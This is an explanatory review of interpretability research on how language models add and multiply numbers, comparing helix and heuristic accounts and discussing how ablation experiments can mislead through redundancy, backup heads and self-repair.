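The answer 74 is only one away from 75, but it is a far weaker rival than 65 or 85. A little noise should therefore produce mistakes of exactly ten. This doesn't depend much on the equal heights, because the wave of period 100 would have to be about 14 times as tall as the others before 73 became a closer rival than 65. (Like 37 and 137, the candidates 75 and 175 tie on these four circles.)

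GPT-J makes the predicted mistakes. It gets 19.5 per cent of the two-digit sums wrong, and more than half of its wrong answers are numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7 per cent of these numerical errors are ten too low and 27.9 per cent are ten too high.

They considered two causes. The first was that the model fails to carry when it builds the helix for a + b, which for 48 + 27 would give 65. If that were the main cause, errors of −10 should occur mostly when the units digits add up to 10 or more. A chi-squared test found no significant tendency for them to do so. The figures above imply more than 400 such errors, a large enough sample to rule out dropped carries as the main cause but not as an occasional one. Dropped carries also can't produce answers that are 10 too high.

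The second was that the model reads the answer from the helix imperfectly. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at GPT-J's final logits for every number from 0 to 198 and found that they usually rise and fall with a period of 10. They also slope downwards, so smaller answers get a small advantage. In the simplified model, a slope of 0.005 per number would put 65 at 3.86 and 85 at 3.76, with 75 at 4.00. With equal amounts of noise, the simplified model would then answer 65 more often than 85, as GPT-J does.

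The first cause should be interpreted more broadly than they do, though. Only the wave of period 100 separates 75 from 65 in the table. If the network placed the sum more than five numbers (18 degrees) too low on that circle, it would answer 65 even if it read the helix perfectly. That would be an error in building the helix, unrelated to carrying, and their test doesn't address it.

The errors also don't favour the helix account over the heuristic account, because a bag of heuristics should make the same mistakes. The answers 65 and 85 satisfy the rules "odd", "divisible by 5" and "ends in 5", and break only rules about size or the tens digit.

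### A smooth wave or a sharp tens digit

*Modular Arithmetic* comes closer to separating the two accounts, with an experiment on neurons in Llama 3 8B whose activations depend on one digit position of the result. While the model computes 347 + 231 = 578, the experiment replaces the activations of the units-digit neurons with those from 347 + 415 = 762. If the model stores the tens digit as a digit, the answer should become 572. If it instead stores an approximate size near 578 and outputs the nearest number ending in 2, the answer should become 582.

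Across 200 such pairs, answers like 572 gained the most probability and answers like 582 gained much less. A smooth wave of period 100 centred on 578 would slightly favour 582, with a score of 0.97 against 0.93 for 572, and would favour the answer of 582's kind in about half of all such pairs. The result suggests that Llama has something sharper than that wave, such as neurons that respond to a tens digit of 7. *Modular Arithmetic* draws the related conclusion that a separate mechanism probably handles carries.

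However, about 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer belong to one of the digit groups, and these groups are much less selective than the sets of 200 neurons per layer in the heuristics study. The sums also have three digits, and nobody has fitted the helix to three-digit sums. A sharp digit need not contradict circles either, since Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are themselves a generalized helix with periods 10, 100 and so on.

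### An ordered sequence or an unordered vote

The two accounts disagree most clearly about order. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe two stages in GPT-J, in which layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum and layers 19 to 27 read it. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules.

The reading stage already works like a vote. Kantamneni and Tegmark ranked the important neurons by how much they change the logits directly, and about 700 of the 4,587 produced 80 per cent of the total direct effect. Most of these (84 per cent) come after layer 18. The logit lens shows that each one typically raises some answers and lowers others at regular intervals, often with the same period as the wave that drives it. These neurons are what the heuristic account calls direct heuristics. Their effects on the logits are too complicated for simple trigonometric functions to fit well, so the helix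 account describes what neurons read more exactly than what they write.

The two studies also agree on roughly when GPT-J computes the answer. Linear probes in the heuristics study could extract the answer starting at about layer 17, which is within the range of layers where Kantamneni and Tegmark say the model builds the sum.

The remaining dispute is whether the later neurons share one representation of the sum or each apply their own rule to a and b. Swapping experiments by Feucht and colleagues support a shared sum in Llama-3.1-8B. If each later neuron worked from the two inputs, swapping an input just after the MLP in layer 18 should still have changed the answer, but by then it had largely stopped doing so.

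The boundary is less sharp for plain sums than for months. Just before that MLP, Feucht and colleagues could swap one number alone in only 62 to 64 per cent of plain sums, compared with more than 93 per cent of questions about months, weekdays and hours. They suggest that the two numbers in a plain sum are already more "fused" by then. So the network as a whole seems to work through stages in order, but within each stage many neurons contribute in parallel and their order hardly matters.

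### Rules outside the helix

The heuristic account covers more kinds of rule, including some that cannot come from the helix's four circles. For example, one Llama neuron responds to differences divisible by 8. The circles cannot distinguish 0, which is divisible by 8, from 100, which is not.

Digit patterns partly fit the helix account. A neuron that adds four equal waves can detect sums ending in 64, but its threshold must be between 3.81 and 4.00, or it will also fire for sums ending in 54 and 74. Another pattern in the heuristics study is a number with 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place. Detecting the hundreds digit would require either another circle, with period 1,000, or the helix's linear component.

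Rules for identical operands depend on a − b. In subtraction this is simply the result, so a helix for the result could cover them. In addition, the formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to each neuron has waves in a, b and a + b but none in a − b. Llama's neurons might supply such waves, because each one multiplies two readings of the stream, and

cos x · cos y = ½ cos(x + y) + ½ cos(x − y)

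If x is the angle for a and y is the angle for b, one neuron can produce both a wave in x + y and a wave in x − y. Nobody has shown that Llama's identical-operand neurons arise this way.

Multiplication is a harder case. On a circle of period 10, 7 sits at 252 degrees. Multiplying by 3 triples the angle to 756 degrees, the same position as 36 degrees, where 21 belongs, and multiplying by 4 quadruples it. Adding the angles of 7 and 3 would give the position of 10 instead. A model could still use circles to represent the two numbers, but it would need another way to combine them. The heuristics study also labelled neurons for multiplication and division, but the helix did worse than PCA on both.

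Neither side claims to have the whole mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues call Fourier features "only a partial view", because calculations also involve many other features and "heuristics relying on these features". They were writing about Zhou and colleagues' study of GPT-2-XL, before the helix paper appeared, but their wording allows for heuristics that use Fourier features. Kantamneni and Tegmark write that the Clock "could be one method of an ensemble", and in a blog post about their paper they consider it likely that language models combine several algorithms.

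### What a shorter description proves

The clear advantage of the helix account is compression. A neuron's input has 10,000 values, one for each two-digit addition problem, and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe them with a formula that has 27 constants. The formula fitted the neurons with the largest effects best, and GPT-J kept most of its performance when the formula's values replaced the real inputs.

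But this does not prove that the neuron works by reading a helix. A table of all 10,000 values would pass the same replacement test perfectly, but that would not show that the model contains the table. Enough waves can also describe any pattern. For example, any rule about the last digit is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, plus a constant. The informative result is that four periods were enough to keep most of the performance.

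Heuristic labels are shorter still, often a few words per neuron, but no one has applied the replacement test to them. Nikankin and colleagues deleted labelled neurons and measured the effect on accuracy. A comparable test would set each neuron to a fixed value when its rule applies and to zero otherwise. If the neuron's real activations follow a smooth wave, this would discard the graded values for neighbouring sums, and accuracy should fall.

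None of these studies applies both descriptions to the same neurons. Naganna and colleagues applied the heuristic labels to Llama models but did not fit waves. Feucht and colleagues come closest, sorting 28 neurons by period. The two parity neurons write in almost the same direction, but one always has a negative activation, so they push the answer opposite ways. The pair is both a modulo heuristic and a Fourier feature, but Feucht and colleagues did not run the heuristics study's labelling procedure on any of the 28.

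A more direct test would rotate only the sum's period-10 circle by 36 degrees, so that a sum ending in 4 appears to end in 5, and then record a neuron labelled "sum ends in 5". If the neuron starts firing for sums ending in 4, it reads the circle. If it doesn't, it detects the last digit through some other part of the residual stream, and the helix account misses something the label describes. Feucht and colleagues moved the circles similarly, but they enlarged them tenfold and measured the model's answers, not the activations of individual neurons.

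## Does the picture hold for longer numbers and for tasks other than arithmetic?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from problems in which each number fits in one token and the model produces every digit of the answer at once. Many models split numbers into single digits, and even Llama 3 needs several tokens for a number with more than three digits. When an answer spans several tokens, the model writes it from left to right, although carries move from right to left.

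### Carries that start too far away

In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The tens add up to 9, and the carry makes 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds add up to 3, and the second carry makes 4, which gives 402. A model that writes one digit per token has to write the hundreds digit first, and whether that digit should be 3 or 4 depends on the units.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models handle this with a heuristic that looks only one digit ahead. To write the hundreds digit, the model adds up the tens digits and estimates the carry from that total, t:

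carry = ⌊t / 10⌋ or ⌊(t + largest possible incoming carry) / 10⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. When adding two numbers, the largest incoming carry is 1, and the two values differ only when t is 9. In 147 + 293, t is 13 and both values are 1. In 147 + 255, t is 9, so the values are 0 and 1, and the heuristic doesn't determine which is correct.

Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B both write one digit per token. On sets of 100 sums with different carry patterns, they struggled with the first digit when the tens added up to 9, whether or not a carry came from the units, and did well on the other sets. Probes gave similar evidence. While the models were writing the hundreds digit, a probe recovered the units digit of the answer less than 24 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. Probes for the tens digit did much better.

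Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4 per cent of the time, close to what the models achieve. But they treat all 19 possible values of t, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. Ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits add up to 9, and in those cases the heuristic can only guess, so with random digits it should be right only 95 per cent of the time. Gemma got 97.1 per cent right with no solved example in the prompt and 98.0 per cent with one. It must therefore get at least 70 per cent of the uncertain cases right, so the one-digit heuristic is probably not the whole mechanism.

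Adding more numbers makes the heuristic less reliable because the carries can be larger. With four numbers, the incoming carry can be as high as 3, and nine of the 37 possible values of t are ambiguous. Baeumel and colleagues predict 88 per cent accuracy on the first digit (85 per cent if the digits are random). Gemma's and Mistral's accuracy fell roughly as predicted with more numbers, but was somewhat lower than predicted for eight to eleven numbers.

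Llama-3-8B writes three digits per token, so the study tested it on six-digit numbers. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, a carry starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds, where 3 + 6 = 9, into the first token of the answer. Llama's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on sums like this, but not on sums where the carry started in the hundreds. So Llama seems to look ahead only one digit, rather than one token. All three models in the study are fairly small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it remains open whether larger ones look further ahead.

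### Separate neurons for separate digits

When an answer fits in one token, different neurons may handle different digits. *Modular Arithmetic*, also led by Baeumel, tests this by copying the activations of neurons associated with a digit position from one sum to another. Copying the units-digit activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573. The table shows the percentage of additions in which the answer changed as intended.

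| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |

When the answer changed, usually only the intended digit changed. In Llama 3 70B, however, the intended change usually did not occur, and for the tens digit in subtraction it occurred only 7.5 per cent of the time. The larger model may spread each digit over more neurons or keep the digits less separate.

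Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, gives a different result. While it prepares the hundreds digit, 70 to 90 per cent of the neurons in each later layer respond to the hundreds. The group that responds to the tens is large only in layers 28 to 31, and no group responds to the units. One would expect this from a model that looks one digit ahead, although the sums in this experiment had no carries.

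### Why long multiplication fails

Long multiplication needs information from many more digits. To work out 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, one multiplies each digit of the first number by each digit of the second and adds up the products that belong to the same place:

| Place | Products | Total with carry | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1×5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tens | 1×1 + 3×5 | 16 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 19 | 9 |
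| Thousands | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 49 | 9 |
| Ten thousands | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 27 | 7 |
| Hundred thousands | 3×5 + 8×0 | 17 | 7 |
| Millions | 8×5 | 41 | 1 |
| Ten millions | none | 4 | 4 |

The thousands digit depends on ten of the sixteen products, four directly and six through carries.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. The models wrote the ones digit first, so they didn't have to predict carries in advance. With ordinary training, a two-layer model got about 81 per cent of the digits right but only about 1 per cent of the complete answers. A model with 12 layers did no better. Both learned the digits at each end of the product but never the middle digits, from the thousands to the millions.

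The same two-layer design got every test problem right when the researchers trained it with implicit chain of thought. In this method, the training examples at first include the intermediate steps, and the researchers remove a few more at each stage until only the question and answer remain. A simpler change, training the model to predict the running totals in the third column of the table as well as the answer, raised its accuracy to 99 per cent. The small network can therefore represent a solution, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

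In the successful model, first-layer heads each read one digit from each number and store the pair at an earlier token. Second-layer heads then collect the pairs needed for the next digit. This looks much more like a fixed procedure than a bag of heuristics. The model also represents digits with waves of period 2, 5 and 10. A constant and these waves, six terms in all, explained 99 per cent of the variance in the final layer and 84 per cent in the embeddings. The embedding figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because six terms would explain about 56 per cent of the variation among ten random values.

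The models in this study are tiny, and Bai and colleagues note that some recent commercial models can multiply long numbers, possibly with the help of tools. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the explanation, arguing that the dependencies are long only because the digits are in a single line. In a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. Both accounts could be right, since language models receive digits in a line.

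### How the numbers reach the last token

A model also has to bring the numbers together before it can apply any rule to them. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) looked for the least communication between tokens that still lets Llama-3-8B solve sums such as A + B + C, with numbers up to 100.

They restricted the model in three stages. For the first 15 of its 32 layers, they replaced each token's vector with its average over many prompts that had the same token in that position and different numbers elsewhere. This keeps general information, such as that the prompt is an addition problem, but removes any influence from the particular numbers at other tokens. In the next two layers, only the last token could read from the others. In the remaining layers, the rest of the calculation had to happen at the last token, with no further input from the others.

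The restricted model still solved 99.5 per cent of the A + B + C problems that the full model solved, so the model doesn't need to store A + B at an earlier token and add C later. In these two layers, 5 of the 64 attention heads were enough for about 95 per cent accuracy, and three of the important heads each read mainly from one of the three numbers. The circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found for two-number problems also copies the numbers in these two layers.

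But the restricted model works only for some ways of phrasing the problem:

| Form of the addition | Full model's accuracy | Share of these kept by restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| A + B = | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| The sum of A and B is | 100% | 100% |
| If you add A to B, you will get | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Word problem about cookies | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| Python program | 99.9% | 0.1% |

In the Python program, the model has to connect the names a and b to their values, which probably requires earlier tokens to exchange information. Naganna and colleagues' finding that formats share neurons is consistent with this, because they left attention and the early layers intact. Together the two studies suggest that the model routes the numbers differently depending on the format but processes them with many of the same neurons.

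Mamidanna and colleagues found a less efficient version of this pattern in the older models Pythia and GPT-J, which needed seven or eight layers of communication instead of two. The restricted models kept only 44 to 79 per cent of the correct answers on problems with two numbers. The method works only when every number is a single token, which excludes models such as Gemma and Qwen. The 2026 study by Naganna and colleagues was limited to small Llama 3 models.

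### A board computed from local rules

Outside arithmetic, the most detailed evidence for a bag of heuristics comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer, now known as OthelloGPT, that learned Othello only from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Othello has far too many possible games to memorise. Linear probes can read from the model's activations whether each square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When researchers edit the activations so that the probes show a different board, the model predicts moves that are legal on that board. Many researchers therefore concluded that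 the network contains a model of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) supports this view and contrasts it with "merely memorizing patterns".

In 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, examined how an eight-layer version with 25 million parameters computes this board. The researchers found many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One rule is that if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule fails when B4 or C4 is the player's own disc, and later layers then correct the mistake. So the network has a model of the board, but it seems to build that model from heuristics.

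The next step is to work out which moves are legal. The researchers counted 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, each a line of opposing discs with the player's own disc at the end. They found 610 neurons that each detect one or more patterns for a single move almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. F1 combines how many of the patterns a neuron catches with how rarely it fires without one. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected 75.2 per cent of the patterns at this threshold. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.9 and included neurons that serve more than one move, the figure rose to 90.6 per cent.

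These shares may be too low. Counting the patterns from the rules gives 1,036 only if we include 76 for the four central squares, where nobody can move because they are occupied from the start. If none of the detected patterns is among those 76, the shares rise to about 81 and 98 per cent.

Removing a single neuron had a small effect. In layers 3 to 6, it lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5 per cent on average. In the last layer, it raised the probability by 15 per cent, so these neurons normally lower it. The researchers suggest that these neurons even out the probabilities, because the training games consisted of random legal moves. They also found neurons that respond to the move number, which could help because corner moves are impossible early in the game.

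The researchers don't rule out that a compact algorithm operates alongside the heuristics. The network is very large for a game as simple as Othello, so it has room for many separate rules that a smaller network might have to combine. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) replaces some of the manual inspection with decision trees, which predict a neuron's activation through a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. If a tree predicts the activation well, the neuron follows a logical rule that can be read from the tree.

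### Facts, orbits and chess

Recalling a fact can also involve adding up partial answers. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) finds several separate mechanisms in language models that add to the score of the correct fact, none of which is enough alone. In an invented example, a prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in. One mechanism might raise the scores of words linked to the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy", and another might raise the scores of all countries. Only "Italy" would get both increases. This is the same kind of voting as in arithmetic, but the study used a small dataset, and it only conjectures that the pattern is general.

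A model can also predict well without having learned the rule that produces its data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests for this with an "inductive bias probe", which examines how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new information. If a model that predicts planetary orbits extrapolates in line with Newton's laws, it should rely on the forces between the bodies, not just the shapes of their paths.

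In Othello, the models tended to generalise from the set of legal next moves. Different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and a model that generalises this way will tend to treat those boards alike. This limits what the earlier board probes show, because a model can contain information about the whole board and still generalise mainly from the part that helps it predict the next move. The test is also useful in practice, since models that did better on it also did better when researchers trained them further on new tasks that depend on the same rules.

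Chess provides some evidence against the idea that networks rely only on simple heuristics. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network used by Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. They found that it represents the best moves for later turns and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends on these representations. A rule that only matches patterns on the current board would not need them. The network could still be using heuristics, though, such as simple rules to suggest and compare future moves.

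### When a set of rules covers every case

The Othello patterns show how a large set of heuristics can amount to a general solution. The whole list can be generated by including, for every square and direction, every possible length of a line of opposing discs that ends in one's own disc. A network that checks all these cases at once does the same work as a computer program that checks them in a loop, but someone who inspects the network's neurons one at a time sees only hundreds of local rules.

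A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* makes this argument using results from circuit complexity, the mathematical study of how many simple operations a computation needs. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can add two binary numbers using units that each perform only a simple logical check. Each circuit handles only one input length, but it still represents an algorithm if one short description can generate the right circuit for every length. Another commenter explains that OthelloGPT might have to work in parallel because the obvious way to track the board takes up to 60 steps, one for each move, and the network has only eight layers.

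Carries can also work this way. In 147 + 255, a carry reaches the hundreds if either of two conditions holds:

- the tens digits add up to 10 or more
- the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits add up to 10 or more

The first condition is the one-digit lookahead. Adding the second makes the rules correct for every pair of three-digit numbers, and a network can check both at once without working through the carries in order. Each extra digit adds one more condition, so adding the leading digits of two twenty-digit numbers correctly requires 19. The failures that Baeumel and colleagues found therefore show that the models lack some of the necessary rules or apply them unreliably, not that heuristics can't add correctly.

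*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a forum post, proposes that networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that never occurred in training. This is plausible for two-digit sums, where a rule about last digits and a rule about size together give the right answer for pairs the model has never seen. But a network can't make up for a missing rule by combining the ones it has. A model that learned only the first carry condition would fail on 147 + 255, however it combined that condition with its other rules.

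## Why can ablation experiments mislead when computation is redundant?

A network with more rules than it needs can lose one and still answer correctly. Researchers who remove one component at a time may therefore conclude that no component matters.

### Three rules and a rival

Suppose three rules each add 1 point to the right answer's score, and the strongest wrong answer gets 1.5 points from elsewhere in the network.

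| Rules left in place | Right answer | Rival | Margin | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | right |
| Any two | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | right |
| Any one | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | wrong |
| None | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | wrong |

Removing any one of the three rules leaves the output unchanged, so testing them one at a time makes all three look unimportant. But only these rules support the right answer, and removing any two flips the output. Small networks that add numbers by representing them on several circles are redundant in a similar way, since one circle works for numbers on which another fails.

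The same test works well on a chain of steps. Adding 48 and 27 in columns takes three steps: adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Leaving out any step gives a wrong answer (65 without the carry), so removing them one at a time identifies all three. Removing two does no further harm, because the answer is already wrong.

Part of the trouble with the three rules comes from what the experimenter records. Removing a rule lowers the margin by 1 even if the output stays the same. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports this pattern in models answering questions about pictures that conflict with what the models learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 attention heads changed many answers, and in 85.5 per cent of those cases no single removal would have changed the answer. Single removals still cut the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. In PaliGemma 3B, only 35.3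 per cent of cases were like this, and one head accounted for 60.3 per cent of the group's effect, so the amount of redundancy varies between models.

Recording the margin does not help when either of two components would be enough. If a neuron fires fully when at least one of its two inputs is active, and both are active, cutting one changes nothing downstream. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the idea of cause behind these experiments, which goes back to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis. On this idea, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This fails under overdetermination, when several causes act and the effect would survive the loss of any one. It also fails under preemption, when one cause acts and an idle backup would otherwise have produced the effect. According to *On Preemption and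 Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), overdetermining causes in standard usage are those that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to, which describes the three rules.

### Necessary, sufficient, complete

An ablation can answer three questions, and each needs its own experiment.

| Question | Experiment | Result for the three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Is it necessary? | Remove it and leave everything else intact | No single rule is, but any two together are |
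| Is it sufficient? | Keep it and remove everything else | No single rule is, but any two together are |
| Is the list complete? | Remove the same items from the list and from the full network, and compare | A list of two rules fails |

The third experiment comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. For a circuit and any subset K of its components, they calculate

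incompleteness = | F(circuit without K) − F(full model without K) |

where F is the average margin between the right answer and the wrong one. A complete circuit keeps this number small for every choice of K.

A simpler check can fail if, for example, a researcher has found rules 1 and 2 but missed rule 3. Keeping only the two known rules gives 2 points against 1.5, so the list is sufficient. Removing both leaves 1 point against 1.5 and the network fails, so the list seems complete. But if the researcher removes only rule 1 from both the list and the network, the list gives the wrong answer with rule 2 alone, while the network still gives the right one with rules 2 and 3. The completeness score that Arora and colleagues use, which removes the whole circuit at once, would also show a problem here if calculated from margins, since it would be 1/3 instead of the ideal 0.

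### What to put in place of the missing part

The result of an ablation also depends on the value the experimenter substitutes for the original activation. For example, a neuron that tracks whether a sum is odd might have an activation of 10 for odd sums and 6 for even ones, with an average of 8. For 14 + 23 = 37, its activation is 10.

- Zero ablation takes away all 10 units, including the 6 that the neuron supplies for every sum.
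- Mean ablation lowers the activation to 8, which removes only what distinguishes this sum from a typical one.
- Swapping in the activation from 21 + 17 = 38 lowers it to 6, which makes the sum look even.
- Swapping in the activation from 12 + 13 = 25 changes nothing, because that sum is odd too, so the neuron appears irrelevant.

Later layers may depend on the constant 6 units without using them to tell odd from even, in which case zero ablation would make the neuron look more important to parity than it is. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation for this reason and because it gave noisy results. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with three different names. All their test sentences mention one name twice, so an average over those would have preserved the fact that a name is repeated, which was part of what they wanted to remove.

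*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes another option for attention heads, which is to replace a head's attention weights with equal weights on every earlier token. The head still copies information but no longer selects which tokens to copy from.

Nikankin and colleagues replaced activations with those from other inputs to find important components, with averages to test the circuit, and with zeros to knock out heuristics. Zeroing a neuron also removes its constant output, which could cause some of the damage from the knockouts. Comparing the results with prompts that a heuristic does not apply to partly controls for this, since those prompts lose the constant output too.

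### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

An ablation is easiest to interpret if the rest of the network carries on as before, but Wang and colleagues found that it may not. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a store, John hands someone a drink, and the model has to name the recipient. The model ranks the correct name above the other 99.3 per cent of the time. Three heads, which they called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. When they removed all three at once, the margin between the names fell by only 5 per cent.

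Eight other heads, called backup name movers, had taken over. Before the removal, four of them had behaved much like name movers, while the rest had copied both names equally or copied the wrong one more.

The usual faithfulness test would not have revealed the backup heads. A small circuit without them came within 0.1 of the full model's margin of 3.56, while the researchers' own 26-head circuit missed by 0.46. Removing random sets of heads, or all the heads with one role, showed that the small circuit was incomplete. The 26-head circuit passed these tests but failed a harder one, in which the researchers added heads to the removed set one at a time to make the gap between the circuit and the full model as large as possible. The gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original margin. They searched this way because testing every subset of the 26 heads would take about 67 million experiments.

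Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so favours networks that tolerate damage. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named player plays. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they remove the layer and let later layers respond.

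In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because damage should spread. In one example, removing the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more. McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the Hydra effect. In the middle layers, where it was strongest, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

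Some of this compensation came from MLPs rather than other attention layers. Late MLPs in this model tend to lower the logit of the top answer, and they lower it less after the removal of a layer that had raised it. Compensation was most regular for layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92 per cent of the variance, but almost all of that layer's compensation came from the MLPs lowering the logit less.

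### Compensation without a backup

When a layer is ablated, a later MLP may compensate by suppressing that layer's output less, without taking over its job. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which one component adds x to a logit and a later component that reads it subtracts 0.7x. Removing the first component lowers the logit by only 0.3x, because the subtraction disappears too. This small drop correctly measures the first component's net contribution, whereas a drop that is small because a backup took over underestimates it. Some of the repair in GPT-2 small comes from reduced suppression. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the compensation for the missing name movers to two heads that normally lower the copied name's logit.

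Rushing and Nanda define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the difference. This compensation is called self-repair, and here it is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measured it for single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families, and found it in many later layers. It was imperfect and varied greatly from token to token. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed it, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them in that model.

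The cause there is normalisation. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the divisor drops to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the old logit is 15, the head adds 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the expected drop seems to have been repaired, although every other component's output is unchanged.

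Rushing and Nanda estimate that when a head is ablated, normalisation makes up for about 30 per cent of its direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough indication, and elsewhere in the paper they give 30 per cent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They also ablated one head in Pythia-160M on the 2 per cent of tokens where it contributed most. The normalisation divisor shrank on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's activation with one from other text, on 99 per cent when they used the average, and on all of them when they used zero. Zeroing another head in the same model sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been helping. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor at its original value.

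This final rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it changes the margins between answers but not which answer comes first. It therefore doesn't affect experiments that count correct answers, such as the heuristic knockouts. Since the margin is the measurement that reveals the three rules, it makes sense to record both the margin and the number of correct answers.

Some substitution is real even after accounting for these artefacts. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started copying names. They also copy names in some ordinary text without any ablation. Rushing and Nanda speculate that these heads respond when a task has not yet been done, rather than existing to replace other heads, and that an earlier head has usually done the task already.

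### Removing several components at once

The obvious remedy is to remove components in groups. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions, does this for all 15 pairs of six heads and calculates

excess damage = damage from removing both − sum of the damage from removing each

The excess is the damage from removing two parts together minus the sum of the damage from removing each alone. If damage means a wrong output, the excess is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 for any two of the three rules and 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 for two steps in a chain. If damage means lost margin, the excess for any two of the rules is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0, because their contributions to the margin add.

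When Zhou and colleagues filtered the short waves out of both attention and the MLPs in GPT-2-XL, the excess damage was almost 50 points of accuracy. This accuracy figure does not show whether the two sources' contributions add together or one source compensates when the other is removed.

Testing every group of neurons quickly becomes impossible. The 3,200 heuristic neurons for one operator form about 5 million pairs and 5.5 billion triples, so researchers have to choose which groups to test. Nikankin and colleagues harmed performance far more by removing neurons chosen for each prompt than by removing one type of heuristic. The three-rule example would predict this, because deleting the "odd" rule leaves the range and last-digit rules in place, whereas the prompt-by-prompt method targets all three. That method needs a trustworthy label for every neuron, and it uses the correct answer to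 decide which labels apply. Large removals also push the network into states that no input could produce, where it may fail for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Experiments therefore need a control that removes the same number of other neurons.

An approach that takes less compute is to remove the least important component, test the remaining ones again and repeat. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes this procedure as a way to allow for compensation. With the three rules, removing one does no harm, and the second test then shows that both remaining rules are essential. Those two rules are sufficient, but a different pair would remain if another rule had been removed first. The review also cites a finding that 70 to 90 per cent of the attention heads in BERT, an older language model, can be removed with little loss. This doesn't mean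 that those heads do nothing, because the remaining heads may compensate for their removal.

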